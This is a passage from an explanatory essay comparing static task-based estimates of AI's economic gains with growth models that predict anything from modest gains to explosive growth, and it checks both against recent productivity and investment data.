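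Gains can also spread through free software, since one team's work can help thousands of others. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that widely used open-source programs would cost about $4 billion to write once, but $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses them had to write its own. Like Fogel's social savings, the larger figure overstates the benefit, because many firms would do without a program if they had to write it. Even a small fraction of it would far exceed the cost of writing the code. AI makes such software cheaper to write, but the figures for app use are flat and so far show no sign of a comparable benefit to consumers.

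AI agents might also save a firm more when other firms have them. A haulier's agent can book a delivery slot in seconds if the warehouse has an agent too, but not if it has to wait for someone to answer the phone. Each agent would then be worth more as others were added, just as a road becomes more useful when it connects to more roads. Imas and colleagues mention a suggestion by Shahidi and colleagues that agents could remove much of the cost of finding trading partners and agreeing contracts. The suggestion is speculative, and Imas and colleagues don't quantify it.

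AI companies also cluster, most visibly around San Francisco. Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) finds that inventors produce more patents when they work near many others in their field, and that spreading them evenly across American cities would reduce the national number of patents by about 11%. The gain from clustering is therefore national, unlike the Tennessee Valley's agglomeration gains, which were cancelled out by losses elsewhere. But Moretti's data predate today's AI companies, and patents are a rough measure of useful ideas. Some of this clustering would also happen without AI, so only part of the benefit would belong in an estimate of AI's effects.

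### Industries that do not exist yet

The economist Arnold Kling objected more broadly in October 2026 that task-based estimates leave out whatever new industries AI makes possible, according to EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI’s Economic Effects*. He compares these estimates with startup slides that multiply the size of a market by the share the company hopes to win. If AI applies to 20% of industries, helps with half of their tasks and improves those by 90%, the economy gains 9%, or less than 1% a year over a decade. Kling thinks this calculation roughly reflects Acemoglu's method.

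Kling's example is the washing machine. Fewer than 15% of American homes had indoor plumbing in 1900, so an analyst at the time might have seen no market for one. Pipes and electric cables later made it an ordinary purchase. That change took half a century, so it matters less to a ten-year estimate, as do the new tasks that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out.

His other example, Ford's assembly line, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Ford introduced it in 1913 and, by Kling's account, cut the time to make a car from 12 hours to 90 minutes. The gain would have looked small because cars were then a small part of the economy, but by the mid-1920s they were a much larger part.

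The 12 hours covered only final assembly, and the price of a car fell by less than assembly time did. The dollar price of a Model T roughly halved between 1913 and the mid-1920s while most other prices rose, so its price relative to other goods fell by about two-thirds. Suppose cars began at 1% of spending. If that share stayed constant, the price cut would raise output by 1.1%. If buyers switched to cars with an elasticity of substitution of 2, the share would rise to 2.9% and output would rise by 2%. The static estimate of 1.1% would then be too low by nearly half, though the gain would still be small compared with the economy's growth over those years.

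Researchers can make the same comparison for AI by checking whether people spend a larger share of their money on things that AI makes cheaper. Car buyers spent a larger share on cars as cars became cheaper, although rising incomes probably explain part of that. In the app marketplaces, developers are offering more apps but usage is not rising, which is closer to the opposite case.

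## What do growth models that go beyond static estimates predict?

Growth models follow the economy from year to year and let the stock of machines and the pace of discovery change, while static estimates hold both fixed. In these models, firms build more capital when a technology makes investment more profitable, and new ideas arrive faster when AI helps with research. Machines also take over more kinds of work as they improve, so a gain that starts small can build up for decades.

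Results from these models range from 1.6% extra GDP in 2030 to growth that becomes infinite within six years. A large result supports the critics of static estimates only if it comes from an effect that a static estimate should have counted.

### More capital

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, follows the American economy to 2030 under three scenarios called modest, substantial and extreme. The 15% growth rate quoted earlier among the replies to Acemoglu comes from the extreme scenario.

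In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the work that people did in 2024, and firms use it for 40% of that, or 12% of the total. It cuts the cost of the work it does by 36%, which is 0.45 in natural logarithms. Labour earns 60% of GDP, so the static formula gives:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Acemoglu's calculation with larger inputs implies that TFP rises by about 3%. But GDP in this scenario is 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI.

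Most of the gap comes from machines that replace workers. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process forms, and an AI system can do the job for $32,000. The static estimate counts the $18,000 saving. If the clerk finds another job and produces $50,000 of something else, the forms still get processed and GDP rises by the full $50,000. The other $32,000 of that increase pays for building the AI system.

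Three quarters of AI's work in the substantial scenario is of this kind, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would otherwise be. GDP rises 8.3%, with higher TFP adding about 3 points, the extra capital adding nearly 6, and higher unemployment subtracting about half a point.

Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 13.8% more of it is worth about 48% of a year's GDP. Replacing the 5% of this extra capital that wears out each year takes 2.4% of GDP, and paying savers their ordinary return of 6.5% takes another 3.1%. Subtracting both from the 8.3% gain in GDP leaves about 2.8%, slightly less than the static estimate. Most of the gap between 3% and 8.3% is therefore GDP that does not add to welfare, and leaving it out of a static estimate of welfare is not an error.

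The GDP figure also depends on how readily investors supply the capital. It falls to 6.4% if they are more reluctant and rises to 10% if they will supply any amount at the usual return. If they supplied none, GDP would rise by only 3%, the same as TFP.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2024's work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
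| TFP gain by the static formula | 0.7% | 3.3% | 15.5% |
| TFP gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The static formula predicts the model's TFP gain well in every scenario, though its estimate is too high in the extreme one because the model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The scenarios differ in the values Korinek and colleagues chose for how much work AI does and how much it saves.

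Those numbers are assumptions, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. From surveys and usage data, Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that firms used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to triple by 2030 to reach the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold to reach the substantial one, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

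In the extreme scenario, almost all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, capital income is 81% higher, and nearly 18% of the workers who started in office and professional jobs are unemployed. The paper also includes a survey of 10,980 American adults. The median answers imply an 8.6% rise in GDP, close to the substantial scenario, although about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

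### Why research adds so little by 2030

People who expect explosive growth usually expect it to come from AI speeding up research. But even in the scenario with extreme change, the stock of ideas (the knowledge that makes workers more productive) is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so when GDP is 32% higher, the research budget is also 32% higher. The bigger budget raises the growth rate of ideas, but only from 1.67% a year to 2.02% by 2030. New ideas also get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that a permanent 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35%. On that basis, the extreme scenario's larger budget would raise the stock by about 10%, but this would take decades.

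The result also reflects the model's assumption that research makes people more productive but never makes AI better or lets it do new tasks. Korinek and colleagues set the pace of AI's improvement in advance, so any speed-up from AI working on AI is already in their assumptions. They say the research effects they estimate are probably a lower bound. They also leave out robots, which is the main reason the paper stops at 2030, as well as financial crises, catastrophic risks and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less and so reduce demand.

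### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do let research feed back into automation, but still get slow growth for decades in their main case. Charles Jones is an author of both papers.

In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at first it saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that the gap has been about 3.6% a year in American private business since 1950. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker when the firm switches would cost about half as much as the worker 20 years later. A static estimate made in the year of the switch would show almost no gain.

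The strongest argument in the growth literature that a one-off static estimate is too low over long periods comes from Jones and Tonetti. They calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. But they measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines took them over. This method put the automated share at a third of tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, their estimate of the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and most of the argument no longer holds.

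Growth is slow in their forecasts because of weak links, the tasks that only people can do and that everything else needs. If AI did some share s of the economy's work perfectly and for nothing, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, and with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by 19% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another of Jones's illustrations, in which cognitive labour is half of the economy's inputs and the gain is again only 19%.

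The 19% is itself a static estimate, and it rests on the strong assumption that the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing anywhere else. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with the same machines as before, output in the same model would rise by about 48%. The true figure would be lower, because many of them would be worse at their new jobs.

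The elasticity is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and published estimates range from below one to above one. In support of low values, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that information technology's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, even though computing became far cheaper and computers are now everywhere.

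Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future at two speeds:

- If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

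In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in the faster case at 13% by 2040, so the numbers are still moving.

In the model, growth explodes if the feedback between ideas, automation and investment has a strength above one. That strength is 0.95 at the pace of private business and about 2 at the pace of the computer industry. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that people alive today would notice little change.

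### When research feeds on itself

Explosive growth depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than discoveries get harder. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest case, in which AI can do all of AI research. Better algorithms then let the same computers run more AI researchers, who produce still better algorithms.

Suppose the quality of the algorithms doubles in the first year. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years. Economists call this a singularity. No real process would reach it, because something else would run short, but growth would be very fast until then. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Epoch AI, an AI research group,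 adds that researchers can't always work in parallel, because some experiments depend on the results of others, and that this could delay the rapid growth.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models the effects of AI across the whole economy. In these models, growth can explode if AI completely takes over the production of both goods and ideas, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can be enough to prevent it.

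Later models reach rapid growth with less automation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, combines a forecast of AI progress based on computing power, a model of which tasks AI automates, and a growth model in which investment and research respond. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% growth requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI also does 30% of the work, and growth is about 15%.

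*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one helps the others. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. Higher output also funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the scenarios, so the difference between infinite growth and a 0.6% gain in ideas does not come from rival schools of economists.

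The models' predictions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how fast AI takes over the tasks that only people can do now, in research as well as in production. Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough, and Jones and Tonetti get an explosion from their own weak-links model when they speed up automation. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and about 4% in the computer industry. Automating half of today's human tasks would take 41 years at 1.7% a year and 17 years at 4%. By a rough comparison, automation runs at about 2.4% a year in the substantial scenario and 9% in the extreme one.

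The historical rate is a weak guide if AI differs from earlier machines. Models can now do software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but AI still does only about 1.4% of the work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to different views about weak links.

Trammell and Korinek review this literature and conclude that fully automating production, with machines that build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

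### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly, and they accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. But they argue that double-digit growth would also require several other things to all go right.

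They calculate that an economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They suspect that if asked how much richer the country will be in 15 years, most people would give an answer that implies a much lower growth rate.

Rapid growth requires automation to spread fast through the whole economy. People also have to keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap, when they might prefer goods and services that still require human work or scarce materials. Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much. Finally, AI has to make technology improve explosively.

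The models support some of these doubts. Jones's figures on computers are consistent with the point about spending. The point about buyers is relevant to the extreme scenario, where output grows by a third but labour income does not rise. Korinek and colleagues do not model weak demand, so they cannot show whether firms would want to build so much.

But the claim that all five conditions must hold is too strong. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth while the stock of ideas hardly changes, so explosive progress across all of science is not necessary. The scenario does assume that AI keeps getting better and cheaper on each task, which may itself require AI to do much of AI research. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion about automated production is also evidence against the need for automated research.

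The most direct counterarguments predate Moll and Imas's essay. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. History cannot settle this disagreement about speed, because nobody has automated anything at the rate the optimists expect. Davidson and colleagues respond more specifically to the point about economy-wide automation. In their simulation, only 5% automation outside software research is enough for an explosion.

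Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. That is a safer claim than the one in their essay, since they would win the bet even if growth reached 12%. Their baseline is growth of 4% to 5%, which is at least twice the American average and several times what the task-based estimates of 2024 implied.

### Do these models include what highways taught?

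A model can follow the economy for decades and still leave out the effects that economists found when they studied roads.

| Model | Spillovers between firms | Gains from density | Wedges | Redesigned firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | Only through shared ideas | No | A slow-moving wage for office workers, but no market power | Only if the assumed saving per task includes it |
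| Jones and Tonetti | Only through shared ideas | No | No, markets are competitive | New methods count as better machines or workers |
| *GATE* | Through ideas | Not a main ingredient | Costs of adjusting investment | Not a main ingredient |
| Davidson and colleagues | Between fields of research | Not a main ingredient | Not a main ingredient | Not a main ingredient |

The large results in these papers come from more automation, more capital and faster research, so they are not evidence that the effects missing from static highway appraisals are large for AI.

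Hornbeck and Rotemberg's calculation for the railways gives a rough idea of what a wedge might add. In the substantial scenario, capital and labour together grow by about 5%. With the railway-era gap of 13 cents per dollar of sales, and sales at 1.6 times GDP, that gives:

0.13 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.010

This would raise the TFP gain from about 3% to about 4%. American manufacturers had a wider gap in 1997, which would more than double the addition. The calculation assumes that AI leads the firms with the widest gaps to expand as much as other firms, and nobody has tested that. If AI mostly moves business from one firm to another, the addition could be close to zero.

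AI could increase or reduce the gains from density. Teams of AI researchers cluster, as inventors do. But if AI does work that once required people to meet, being near others may matter less. No model in the table includes cities or regions, although Korinek and colleagues mention regional differences as a future extension.

Whether an estimate captures redesigned work, such as chains in which AI does several steps before anybody checks, depends partly on how researchers measure the savings. Korinek and colleagues start from the results of field trials and leading firms, so their estimates include whatever reorganisation those firms had already done. In the extreme scenario they also let the saving grow each year, which allows for later redesign but does not explain where it would come from.

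### The record so far

American labour productivity grew by about 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, up from about 0.8% from 2012 to 2017. Five of those seven faster years came before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI can't explain most of the improvement. In an October commentary, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) argues that the AI boom has not appeared in the productivity data and will not until companies use AI to build new things instead of cutting costs.

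The models also do not predict a visible boom yet. Applied to Korinek and colleagues' own estimates for mid-2026, the static formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024. That is 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year, which could easily go unnoticed in official statistics because revisions and the business cycle often move the figures by more. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Weak data in 2026 are therefore poor evidence against large effects later, though they don't make such effects more likely.

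AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the surge in data-centre construction. This construction and its equipment now cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet Furman finds that the surge has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and so does not count towards American output. Including the extra household spending from higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

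These are effects on demand, like the wages paid to a road crew during construction, and they leave out any benefit from using the data centres. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is beginning to appear too, but calls the signs debatable and "not large". If the building and the share gains both went away, growth would be about half a point lower in the following year. As AI spending has grown, private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

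Furman's numbers can also be used to check the substantial scenario, which needs extra capital worth about 48% of a year's GDP by the start of 2030. Furman expects spending on data centres to reach 1.6% of GDP above its earlier trend by the end of 2026. Three and a half years at that rate would add less than 6% of GDP. If the rate rose by half a point of GDP each year, as in Furman's faster case, the total would still be under 10%. Computer chips wear out quickly and have to earn more per dollar each year than buildings do, so a smaller stock might do the same work, but the gap is still wide. Unless investment grows far beyond what Furman considers, GDP would rise by much less than 8.3% even if AI did 12% of the work, and the gain would be closer to the 3% in the static estimate.

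GDP can also miss gains. If someone uses a chatbot to fill in a tax return and no longer pays an accountant $200, GDP may fall by $200 even though that person is better off. Korinek and colleagues do not count the value of using AI at home, most of which lies outside GDP, and Moll and Imas agree that the statistics may not pick up all of the benefit.

The economist Diane Coyle makes a related argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), which is that once a technology becomes cheap, spending moves to whatever is still scarce. She expects that to be human relationships and trust. The work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to under half a second in the late twentieth. Generating electricity is now about 2% of British GDP and printing is 0.5%, though the rest of the economy depends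 on both.

By this argument, AI's share of GDP could shrink as AI becomes more useful. Coyle does not estimate how much benefit GDP leaves out, so the missing gains could be small or larger than all the gains the models include.
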